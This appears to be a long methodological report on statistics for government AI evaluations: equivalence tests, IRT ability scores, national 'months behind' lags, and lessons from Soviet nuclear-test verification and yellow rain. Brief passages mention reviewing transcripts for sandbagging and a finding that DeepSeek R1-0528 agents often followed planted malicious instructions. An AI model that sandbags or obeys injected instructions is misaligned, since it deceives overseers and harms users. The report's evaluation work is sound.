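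To support a claim that two models perform equally well, an institute needs an equivalence test, in which it decides in advance how large a difference would matter and then shows that the true difference is probably smaller. If the institute chose 15 percentage points, it would run both models, calculate a 90% interval for the difference in their success rates, and call them equivalent only if the whole interval lay between −15 and +15. (A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error at each end.) If both models really succeeded 25% of the time, the institute would need about 143 attempts with each for an 80% chance of passing this test. Each successful Kimi attempt cost about $42, so 143 attempts at that price would cost about $6,000.

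Each model failed all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, so the exact interval for its success rate runs from 0 to 26.5%. Because Zero Energy is too hard for both models, it can't show which is better, but it does separate them from stronger models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

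The average number of steps gives more information than the count of complete attacks, and the two models were close on that measure too. AISI's word "comparably" fairly describes its results, as long as readers don't take it to mean "equally". Its most important finding for defenders is that a model anyone can download can attack a small network with basic protections. Kimi's three successes show this whether or not Mythos 5 is slightly better at such attacks.

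### Simple formulas and statistical models

Institutes have little shared guidance on these calculations. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government evaluators, advises checking in advance whether a benchmark has enough tasks to detect a difference of interest. But it does not cover how to interpret results, and it only partly covers tests of AI agents. NIST's guidance and a method from AISI go further.

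NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which, like item response theory, estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It tried this method on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. When used to estimate performance on questions like those in the benchmarks, the method produced scores similar to simple averages but with narrower uncertainty intervals. It also helped identify questions that might be faulty. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings had little to do with how hard each question was for the AI models.

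The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies between questions. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, but a benchmark with few tasks provides little data for doing so.

AISI's method is for results that come in layers, such as runs within tasks, tasks within subjects and subjects within a whole evaluation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes hierarchical Bayesian models that estimate all the layers at once. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values, called a prior, and updates it with the results. With only one layer and a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely, K3's one success in ten gives a 95% range of 2.3% to 41.3%, close to the exact interval.

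A hierarchical statistical model uses results from one task to inform the estimate for another. Suppose an AI model completes one range in 1 of 10 attempts but averages 40% on several similar ranges. If that average gets the same weight as ten attempts, the estimated success rate on the first range becomes (1 + 4) / (10 + 10), or 25%. The weight is calculated from how much success rates differ between ranges.

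A hierarchical model, which estimates the score on each task partly from results on the others, is useful when an institute has many tasks with a few runs of each. It helps less with three cyber ranges, which are too few to show how much ranges differ in general, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Borrowing from other tasks can also hide a real weakness or an unusual strength. According to the documentation for *HiBayES*, AISI's software for fitting these models, evaluators should use it only after exploring their data and understanding the candidate statistical models.

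For a quick evaluation, exact intervals for small counts and standard errors based on whole tasks are usually enough, and another institute can check them in minutes. An institute with time to fit a hierarchical model should publish the results beside the simple ones and repeat the calculation with a different prior. If the conclusion changes, the institute needs more tasks before relying on the result.

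## Turning scores into "months behind"

Officials often want a single figure for how far a foreign model trails their own country's best. Institutes usually give a capability lag, the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival that performs as well. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the most capable American models at the time. To get that figure, it combined results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, then converted the gap in scores into a gap in time.

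### From test results to an ability score

CAISI uses a simple form of item response theory (IRT), the method behind V4 Pro's imputed cyber score. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is the logistic function of the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above.

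CAISI's software estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the recorded successes and failures. For V4 Pro, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted chances unchanged, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale where 400 points means a tenfold change in the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). One logistic unit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. A tenfold change is therefore ln 10, or about 2.303 units, so one unit is about 174 points (400 / 2.303).

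Suppose a benchmark has five tasks with a difficulty of 600 points and five with a difficulty of 1,000, and a model solves five of the ten. Its estimated ability is 800, because a model at that level has a 76% chance of solving each easier task and a 24% chance of solving each harder one, which gives an average of five. With this form of IRT, only the number of successes matters, so a model that solved all the hard tasks and none of the easy ones would also score 800.

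### How V4 Pro came out eight months behind

The table gives CAISI's results for V4 Pro and three American models. The percentages are shares of tasks solved, and the last row gives ability in points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (imputed) |
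| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
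| **Overall ability** | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which gives it about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. V4 Pro's 51-point lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini is within the combined margin of error of about 54 points.

Readers can't work out the 460 points directly from the percentages. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, 71% against 32% is a fivefold difference in the odds of success, which converts to only 286 points. A benchmark average tends to understate the gap because it includes tasks that are too easy or too hard to separate the two models.

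To convert points into months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It then fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, those that scored higher than every earlier model from that country. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 starts the lines at OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason at length before answering. An evaluator can then find the date when the American line reached the Chinese model's score and count the months from there to the Chinese model's release:

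lag = (American line at the rival's release − rival's score) / monthly rise of the line

GPT-5.5 came out a day before V4 Pro, so its score can stand in for the American line on that date. If the frontier rose about 460 points in eight months, it rose an average of about 57.5 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score equals about half a month. Including the margin of error on GPT-5.5's score raises this to 0.7 months.

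A simpler method is to find an earlier model with a similar score. CAISI judged that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months before V4 Pro came out, so the two methods agree.

### What a single benchmark would show

When UK AISI / CAISI assessed Kimi K3, the model's overall cyber score rested on ExploitBench alone. An idealised calculation, which is not CAISI's figure, shows how much precision an institute loses with so few tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 41 yes-or-no tasks of equal and known difficulty, and a model solves 32% of them. The standard error of its ability is:

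1 / √(41 × 0.32 × 0.68) = 0.335 units, or 58 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 114 points. At 57.5 points a month, that is about two months either way. An institute with only this benchmark could not reliably tell a four-month lag from a six-month one.

The real interval could be wider or narrower. If the model had a 60% chance on half the tasks and a 4% chance on the rest, its average would still be 32%, but the interval would grow to about ±143 points, or two and a half months. ExploitBench's partial credit adds some information, which could narrow the interval. The cyber frontier may also rise at a different speed from the overall one, which would change the conversion from points to months.

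### Different tasks, different lags

AISI's July 2026 study compared open-weight models with closed ones only on cyber tasks. It matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it and counted the time between their releases, rather than fitting an ability scale. On 70 tasks that each tested a specific skill, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty.

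The table shows AISI's results on these tasks and on the cyber range "The Last Ones" alongside results from CAISI and the developers. The models in brackets are the ones each tester considered most similar.

| Tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's chosen benchmarks | About 2 months (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4) | 2 months or less, coding only (between Opus 4.7 and 4.8) |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 5 months (Opus 4.5) | 4 months (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex) |
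| CAISI's cyber index | Not stated | 4 months (Opus 4.6) |
| CAISI's overall index | 8 months (GPT-5) | 6 months (GPT-5.2) |
| AISI's "The Last Ones" | About 7 months or more (below Sonnet 4.5) | Almost 7 months (Opus 4.5) |

V4 Pro's lag ranges from two months to eight, while the sampling error in CAISI's estimate is half a month. A confidence interval doesn't show how the estimate would change if the institute tested a different kind of ability.

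CAISI's results show how much the choice of benchmarks matters. An institute that ran only the five science and mathematics benchmarks would have put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6, a model less than three months older. On the other four, V4 Pro trailed by 5 to 17 points.

Public tests tend to give shorter lags than private ones. *How far behind are open models* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, but badly run hosts could also explain some of the difference.

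The lag also depends on how fast the frontier is improving on a task, because it equals the gap in scores divided by the frontier's monthly rise. A 200-point gap is a two-month lag on tasks where the frontier is rising by 100 points a month, and a five-month lag on tasks where it is rising by 40.

Some of the disagreement comes from how testers choose a matching model. AISI matched V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on its narrow tasks, which puts V4 Pro five months behind. In *Import AI 465*, Clark read the same chart as placing V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, or five to eight and a half months behind. On that reading, AISI's result is compatible with CAISI's estimate of eight months.

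The agreement on GLM-5.2's cyber ability is more reassuring, because AISI and CAISI used different tasks and methods and both found it comparable to Opus 4.6's.

AISI also concluded that the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months, from between six and ten through most of 2025. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because the newer range comes from two open-weight models, the older one comes from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail, and the two ranges overlap. In December, AISI reported that the gap had "broadly held".

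### The assumptions behind the number

CAISI's overall score treats ability as a single quantity, so it assumes that a model that is better at mathematics is also better at cyber tasks, to the same degree. This is only roughly true, since GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but four months behind on cyber tasks. CAISI's form of IRT also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI says it chose this form because it is simple and predicts results well. Those are reasonable grounds for reporting an average, but not for making a claim about any one domain.

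Before publishing, an institute can check whether a single ability score fits the models' results. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ranks models by how many tasks they solve and tasks by how many models solve them, then measures how often individual results contradict those rankings. Frequent contradictions suggest that one score can't describe the models well.

*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning that AI benchmarks have many tasks but few test-takers, and that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate each task's difficulty well. CAISI had 35. Random errors in the difficulty estimates partly cancel out over hundreds of tasks, but CAISI has not said whether its margin of 28 points allows for them. An institute could check its own estimates by simulating results from its fitted model and seeing whether the same method recovers the difficulties used in the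 simulation.

In evaluating V4 Pro, CAISI gave the same weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. This is easy to explain and hard to manipulate, but no one has shown that mathematics and cyber should count equally for any particular decision. The mathematics tests got a fifth of the weight, although they barely distinguish recent models.

The domains also changed between reports. The 15 benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report do not include ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning test on which V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by the most. The drop in the estimated lag, from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, may therefore be partly due to the change in tests.

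The American frontier may not have risen in a straight line. If GPT-5 scored about 800, like V4 Pro, and Opus 4.6 was near the frontier when it came out in February, the frontier rose by about 33 points a month from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and about 103 a month from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. A 28-point error would equal nearly a month of progress at the slower rate and about eight days at the faster one. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 puts a 95% band around each line, but the band covers only the straight lines that could plausibly fit the data, not curves.

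Developers finish models before their release dates. scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. If American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release finished models, release dates make the Chinese companies look closer than they are. An institute can't easily correct for this because the dates when Chinese companies finish their models are mostly unknown.

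The right date to use for a model depends on the decision being made. An official studying competition between laboratories would want the date the model was completed. A cyber defence agency would want the date anyone could download the weights, which for Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelve days after Moonshot launched its service.

**Unreleased models.** A company may never release its strongest model, or may release it only to selected customers. CAISI's May chart covered only publicly released models, so it could not show how far V4 Pro trailed American models that had not been publicly released. Leaving those models out makes the lag between laboratories look shorter, but it has less effect on a comparison of what ordinary users can get.

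### Epoch AI's estimates

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, also uses IRT, but it works with whole benchmark scores and lets some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others. GPT-5 scores 150 by definition. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

Epoch AI did not publish lags for individual models with these data, but its scores and dates are enough to calculate them. The table shows lags counted from the release dates of the frontier models that scored just above and just below the Chinese model, and lags counted from the date Epoch AI's trend line reached the Chinese model's score.

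| Chinese model | Epoch AI score | Lag from neighbouring models | Lag from trend line | CAISI's overall lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | 8.5–10.4 months | 9.2 months | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 6.9–8.3 months | 8.6 months | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 months | 5.1 months | Not published |

These figures support CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was much further behind than DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggested. Epoch AI's 90% interval for V4 Pro's score runs from 147.5 to 151.2, which corresponds to a lag of about 7.5 to 11 months on the trend line. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both use IRT, a straight-line trend and some of the same public benchmarks.

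The table also shows how suddenly a national lag can change. K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and cut the lag on the trend line by three and a half months. Until a country releases a better model, its lag grows every time the frontier advances, so any lag figure needs a date.

Epoch AI's published averages are shorter, mainly because it defines catching up more generously. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When it required the open model's main score to be higher, the average rose to six months. The average gap in the same period was 8 points, which at 14 points a year would be almost seven months.

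Small differences in the rule can also change the estimated lag. In an earlier comparison of American and Chinese models, Epoch AI treated models within one point of each other as equal, and counted from the last day on which the leading American model was no better. It found that the lag since 2023 averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14. Under that rule, V4 Pro would be six and a half months behind on the September scores, counting from the release of GPT-5 Pro, which scored 1.05 points higher. If GPT-5 Pro had scored a tenth of a point lower, the count would have started with Gemini 3 Pro and the lag would have been about five months.

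Epoch AI's more recent work also shows that the lag varies with the subject and the index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on 3 December. It puts Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind, so a lag for open-weight models is not always a lag for China.

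### How long until a rival catches up

These lags all measure how long ago the leading country's best models were as capable as the rival's are now, but a cyber defence agency needs to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best. The two periods are the same only if both countries' models improve at the same steady rate.

In July, scaling01 used a preliminary Epoch score for Kimi K3 to estimate the lag in two ways. It estimated that K3 was four to five months behind the frontier, but that the trend in Chinese models would not reach Mythos Preview's estimated level until March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch (90% range about 9 to 14 months). The forecast assumed that the Chinese trend would continue unchanged, and it relied on a converted score for Mythos Preview because Epoch AI had not published one.

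On cyber tasks, the catch-up seems to have happened sooner. AISI's finding that K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Mythos 5 covers only one domain, so it does not refute a forecast about overall ability. But if Mythos 5 is at least as good at these attacks as Mythos Preview was, defenders who expected to have 11 months from Mythos Preview's launch had about seven before Moonshot published the weights of a comparable model.

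## Errors that confidence intervals leave out: Soviet nuclear tests and yellow rain

CAISI's margin of 28 points on DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability score accounts for chance but not for systematic error, which pushes every result the same way. A filter that blocks some of a model's answers causes systematic error, as does a scaffold that suits another company's models better. More runs narrow the interval but leave it centred on the wrong value. The United States had this problem when it measured Soviet nuclear tests from thousands of kilometres away. When it accused the Soviet Union of toxin warfare, its evidence lacked controls and replication.

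### A Nevada formula in Kazakhstan

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country had inspectors at the other's test site, so both relied on seismic waves. American analysts used P waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound does and arrive first. They measured the waves' height at stations around the world, took the logarithm and corrected for distance to get a magnitude. They then averaged the stations' magnitudes and converted the result into a yield, the power of the explosion, with a formula of this kind:

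magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

To find A and B, the analysts used American and some French tests whose yields were known, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The rock deep under the Nevada test site is hot, perhaps even partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on cold, solid rock that lets more of the energy through, so a Soviet explosion produced a larger magnitude than an American one of the same yield.

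Because the scale is logarithmic, a small offset in magnitude makes a large difference to the yield. If the Soviet site adds 0.35 to the magnitude and the slope B is 0.75, the Nevada formula multiplies the true yield by:

10^(0.35 / 0.75) = 2.9

A test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would look like one of about 440 kilotons. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives a separate formula for magnitude at each site: 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(yield) for Semipalatinsk and 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀(yield) for Nevada. The Semipalatinsk formula gives a 150-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 6.08, which corresponds to about 470 kilotons in the Nevada formula.

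The United States had seen this error in one of its own tests. In 1965, it set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) cite this case in *The Politics of Verification* to show that the need for a correction was clear long before the treaty.

### The "likely" violations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force office that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested in private. In 1977, the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the Nevada formula needed a correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure it would not underestimate a Soviet test.

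*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the government's correction as 0.2 magnitude units and estimates the true offset at 0.35 to 0.45. If the offset was 0.35, the correction was 0.15 too small, and a legal 150-kiloton test would still have looked like a test of about 240 kilotons. The panel had preferred false alarms to missed violations. That preference is legitimate when setting a standard of proof, but the panel built it into the yield estimates, where officials were less likely to notice it.

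The Reagan administration then used the measurements to publicly accuse the Soviet Union. In a message to Congress, Reagan (1984) described "an expanding pattern of Soviet violations or possible violations" of arms agreements. A report by the United States Government (1985) repeated the previous year's finding that the Soviet Union had likely broken the limit on test yields. The administration reached the same conclusion in December 1985 and March 1987.

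The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced the 1977 correction to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, and that it made tests of around 300 kilotons appear legal when they were not. The suspicion had some merit, since anyone who chooses a correction after seeing the results can use it to explain away a violation. To answer it, scientists needed evidence for the offset that did not assume Soviet compliance.

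Evernden and Marsh had several kinds of evidence. Rayleigh waves travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock that weakens P waves under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, the Nevada formula gave P-wave yields three to four times as large as the yields from Rayleigh waves. The time that P waves took to reach a station at Semipalatinsk pointed to an offset of 0.45, and the mix of frequencies in the waves pointed to 0.35.

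They also compared the seismic yields with American intelligence estimates, based on other evidence, that new Soviet missiles carried warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, the Soviet Union appeared to have tested little in that range before the limit took effect, but to have tested five bombs of 600 to 800 kilotons that matched no known warhead. A correction of 0.35 put the same five tests at 400 to 500 kilotons. This comparison is weaker evidence than the Rayleigh waves because it assumes that the Soviet Union tested the warheads at full power.

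Even with an offset of 0.45, the largest Soviet tests under the treaty averaged about 175 kilotons, which still favoured the accusers. Evernden and Marsh expected further seismological work to explain the excess, but they had not yet shown that it would.

### What the uncertainty factors meant

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated the size of Soviet and American nuclear tests in the same way. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method, and so did about the same number of American tests. About half of the tests conducted at the limit should have estimates slightly above it. The agency found that all the Soviet estimates were within the 90% range expected of tests that obeyed the limit.

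Officials often described seismic monitoring as accurate to "a factor of two", meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Witnesses for the Defense Department told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore have had a true yield as high as 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and an equal chance of measuring above 600.

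The Office of Technology Assessment thought that the factor of two understated what seismologists could do.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Range for a 150-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|---|
| P waves alone, as officials usually described it | 2 | 75–300 kilotons |
| Several kinds of wave, without calibration | 1.5–1.6 | About 95–240 kilotons |
| Several kinds of wave, with calibration explosions at the Soviet site | 1.3 | 115–195 kilotons |

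Combining independent methods reduces random error. If each method has an uncertainty factor of 2, combining two gives a factor of 1.6, and combining three gives 1.5. But the agency warned that this does not reduce systematic error, such as error from the difference between the test sites.

Suppose that three methods shared the leftover bias and measured a legal 150-kiloton test at 240 kilotons. One method alone would give a range of 120 to 480 kilotons, which includes the true yield. Combining all three would narrow the range to 160 to 360 kilotons, which excludes the true yield and would turn a doubtful accusation into a confident but false one.

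### The Joint Verification Experiment

As a remedy, the treaty required each country to tell the other the yields of two explosions from every geologically distinct part of its test sites, but only after ratification. The US Senate delayed approval partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. The countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

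Later that year, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other measure one of its explosions on site. The American method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed and shortened the cable as it spread. Engineers calculated the speed of the shock wave from how fast the cable shortened, and used that speed to estimate the yield.

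Both governments kept the official results secret. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) cites a New York Times report that American instruments measured the Soviet explosion at 115 kilotons and Soviet instruments measured it at 122. These yields fitted the formula that Sykes and his colleagues had built for the site using a geological correction. Using the two formulas that Khalturin and colleagues give, anyone who treated an explosion of that size at Semipalatinsk as a Nevada test would have estimated its yield at about 380 kilotons.

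Van der Vink and Paine report that CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation of the limit, while Soviet seismologists put it at 140 from a distance. Access to the site had improved the measurement, but CORRTEX still had an uncertainty factor of about 1.3, so the American claim that the explosion was below the limit is plausible.

In February 1990, the Bush administration said only that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had been too large. The Senate approved the treaty that September. Using better formulas, Sykes estimated yields between 157 and 170 kilotons for five tests under the treaty. He judged them consistent with compliance but could not rule out that some had exceeded the limit by 10% or less.

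Van der Vink directed the congressional study and co-wrote the 1993 history, so the study and the history are not independent judgements. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had helped set up seismic stations near the Soviet site, and both men wanted further limits on testing. The case against the accusation is still strong, because it also rests on LONGSHOT, Rayleigh waves and the on-site measurements.

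### Yellow rain

In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in South-East Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people fell sick and died. The physical evidence was one sample, a leaf and stem from Cambodia in which a university laboratory had found three of these toxins, all trichothecenes. The US government had no proper set of control samples from places without a reported attack, so it couldn't say how often the same toxins occurred there naturally.

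More samples followed, but nearly all the positive results came from the same laboratory. The US Army's chemical laboratory tested roughly 80 samples and found no trichothecenes. Britain's laboratory at Porton Down found none in its samples either.

The yellow spots consisted largely of pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviet Union had added it to help deliver the toxin. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that the spots were bee feces. The pollen grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them, and wild honeybees in the region leave their nests in large groups to defecate. The bees fly so high that people below may see only the yellow drops. In 1984, Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley were caught in such a shower in Thailand.

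The interviewers also spoke mostly to refugees who said they had seen or suffered an attack, and did not ask a comparison group the same questions. American officials who investigated further in Thailand from 1983 could not confirm the earlier accounts.

Defenders of the accusation reply that bee droppings explain the spots but not the illnesses and deaths, or the toxins reported in the blood and urine of people who described attacks. They add that toxins may have broken down before other laboratories tested for them. The US government has never withdrawn the charge. Given these arguments, some refugees may have suffered a chemical attack of some kind, but the samples are not good evidence of one, because without controls and replication nobody can tell whether a positive result came from a weapon, natural mould or a laboratory error.

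In a 1985 report, the United States Government called the breach of the nuclear limit only "likely", but stated outright that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. The broader conclusion was correct, since President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme, but his admission did not confirm yellow rain. Likewise, an institute can be right that a developer is hiding something even if the test it used proves nothing.

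### Calibrating on a model the institute knows

An institute can look for its own version of the Nevada error if it has full access to at least one model. UK AISI, for example, can test some American models with their filters off and with the developer's advice. It could test one of them again as it has to test a foreign model, through the public API with an ordinary scaffold and no help from the developer. The drop in score would be an estimate of the bias caused by limited access.

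Suppose the reference model scores 60% with full access and 50% through the limited route. The bias in logistic units is:

ln(0.60 / 0.40) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0.41

The correction is about 70 points on CAISI's scale, or more than a month of progress at the pace implied by CAISI's V4 Pro results. The institute should add it in logistic units and then convert the result back to a percentage. A foreign model that scored 40% through the limited route would rise to 50%, but one that scored 10% would rise only to 14%. Adding ten percentage points to every score would instead double the second model's score to 20%.

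The correction also has a margin of error. If each of the reference model's scores came from 100 independent results, the standard error of the difference would be about 50 points. The 95% interval would run from −27 to 168, so the institute could not be sure that the limited route had lowered the score. It would need about 800 results by each route to reduce the standard error to 17 points. Giving the model the same tasks by both routes should lower the number of results needed, because differences in task difficulty would then largely cancel out.

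Even with 800 results, the correction would widen a published margin of 28 points to about 44. The wider margin better reflects the uncertainty, provided that the correction applies to the foreign model.

### When the correction carries over

A correction measured on one model applies to another if limited access worsens both models' results in the same way and by about the same amount. Using the correction without checking this would repeat the mistake of applying the Nevada calibration to Soviet tests.

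| What lowered the reference model's score | Does the correction carry over? |
|---|---|
| Time limits or dropped connections | Probably, if both models work at similar speeds and meet the same faults |
| A token cap | Only in part, because some models make better use of extra tokens |
| The provider's filters | No, unless the foreign provider blocks similar requests |
| An unsuitable scaffold | No, if engineers built it around domestic models |
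| Lack of the developer's advice | Uncertain, because some models depend more on special settings |

The error can go in either direction. If an American company's cyber filter caused the whole fall from 60% to 50%, and the foreign service has no such filter, the correction would make the foreign model look 70 points stronger than it is. If the scaffold suits American models, the reference model may lose almost nothing while the foreign model loses much more, and the correction would be too small. In Japan's first test of GLM-5.3, for example, testing an American model that worked well with the original settings would not have revealed the fault.

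To find out what caused the fall, the institute can lift one restriction at a time on the reference model. If turning off the filters raises the score from 50% to 57%, only the remaining three points of the fall could apply to a foreign service without filters. The institute should then check whether the cause of those three points is present in the foreign test.

A good reference resembles the foreign model in whatever makes limited access distort the results. LONGSHOT was an American explosion, but the cool rock beneath it made it a better reference for Semipalatinsk than Nevada was. For a new Chinese model behind an API, the best reference may be an older open-weight model from the same company. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, an institute could have run Kimi K2 Thinking both from its own copy and through Moonshot's API, if the company still offered it there. K3 would probably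 have shared more of the service's filters and software with K2 Thinking than with an American model.

A correction can be wrong even when it comes from a close reference. Sykes found that the correction varied within the Soviet test site. Explosions in the north-east had magnitudes about 0.145 lower than explosions of the same yield in the south-west, enough to change the estimated yield by a factor of 1.5. An institute should therefore use several reference models and see how much their corrections differ. If one model loses 20 points and another loses 150, the average of 85 is a poor estimate of a third model's loss, and the institute should report the spread.

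The institute should choose the correction before it sees the foreign model's score, and publish the score with and without it. It should set the correction at its most likely value, and account for any preference for false alarms over missed dangers in the threshold it has agreed with officials. If the company later releases the weights, the institute can test the same model both with the weights and through its original access, much as the Joint Verification Experiment allowed on-site and distant measurements of the same explosion. It can then correct its first estimate and learn how far to trust the next one.

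### Blind controls and independent replication

Calibration deals with a bias that the institute has thought to measure, but controls can expose others. An institute should test a known strong model and a known weak one through the same route as the foreign model. If the strong model fails, the test probably understates ability. If the weak one succeeds on tasks well beyond its ability, the answers may have leaked or the scoring may be wrong. A few impossible tasks are also useful, because any recorded success on them must be false.

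Controls matter most when staff have to use judgement, as they do when reading transcripts for signs of sandbagging. If reviewers find such signs in 12 of 40 transcripts from a Chinese model and 11 of 40 from an American one, the result gives no reason to single out the Chinese model. The American nuclear tests that appeared to break the limit served as the same kind of control for the Soviet tests.

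The reviewers should not know which model wrote which transcript. Someone else can remove the models' names, give each file a code and shuffle the files. A model's style may still give it away, so the reviewers should also guess which model wrote each transcript. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed and their judgements deserve less weight.

A second institute should then repeat any finding that would support a serious accusation, such as deliberate deception by a developer. It should use its own scaffold and accounts, and should not see the first institute's score until it has finished. If it reruns the first institute's code, it may catch a careless mistake or an unlucky run, but it will reproduce any bias in that code. The two institutes should also compare their records to confirm that they tested the same model.

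Replication is useful only if someone investigates the differences. Two institutes should trace a gap like the unexplained one between GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores by exchanging logs and changing one setting at a time. If they cannot find the cause, they should publish both scores and treat the difference as a rough measure of systematic error.

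## Reporting to policymakers without overclaiming

The first foreign models CAISI evaluated came from DeepSeek. In September 2025, it compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance.

| Subject | CAISI's main result |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cyber, it solved over 20% more tasks. |
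| Cost | One American model cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model, on average, for similar performance. |
| Hijacking | Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. |
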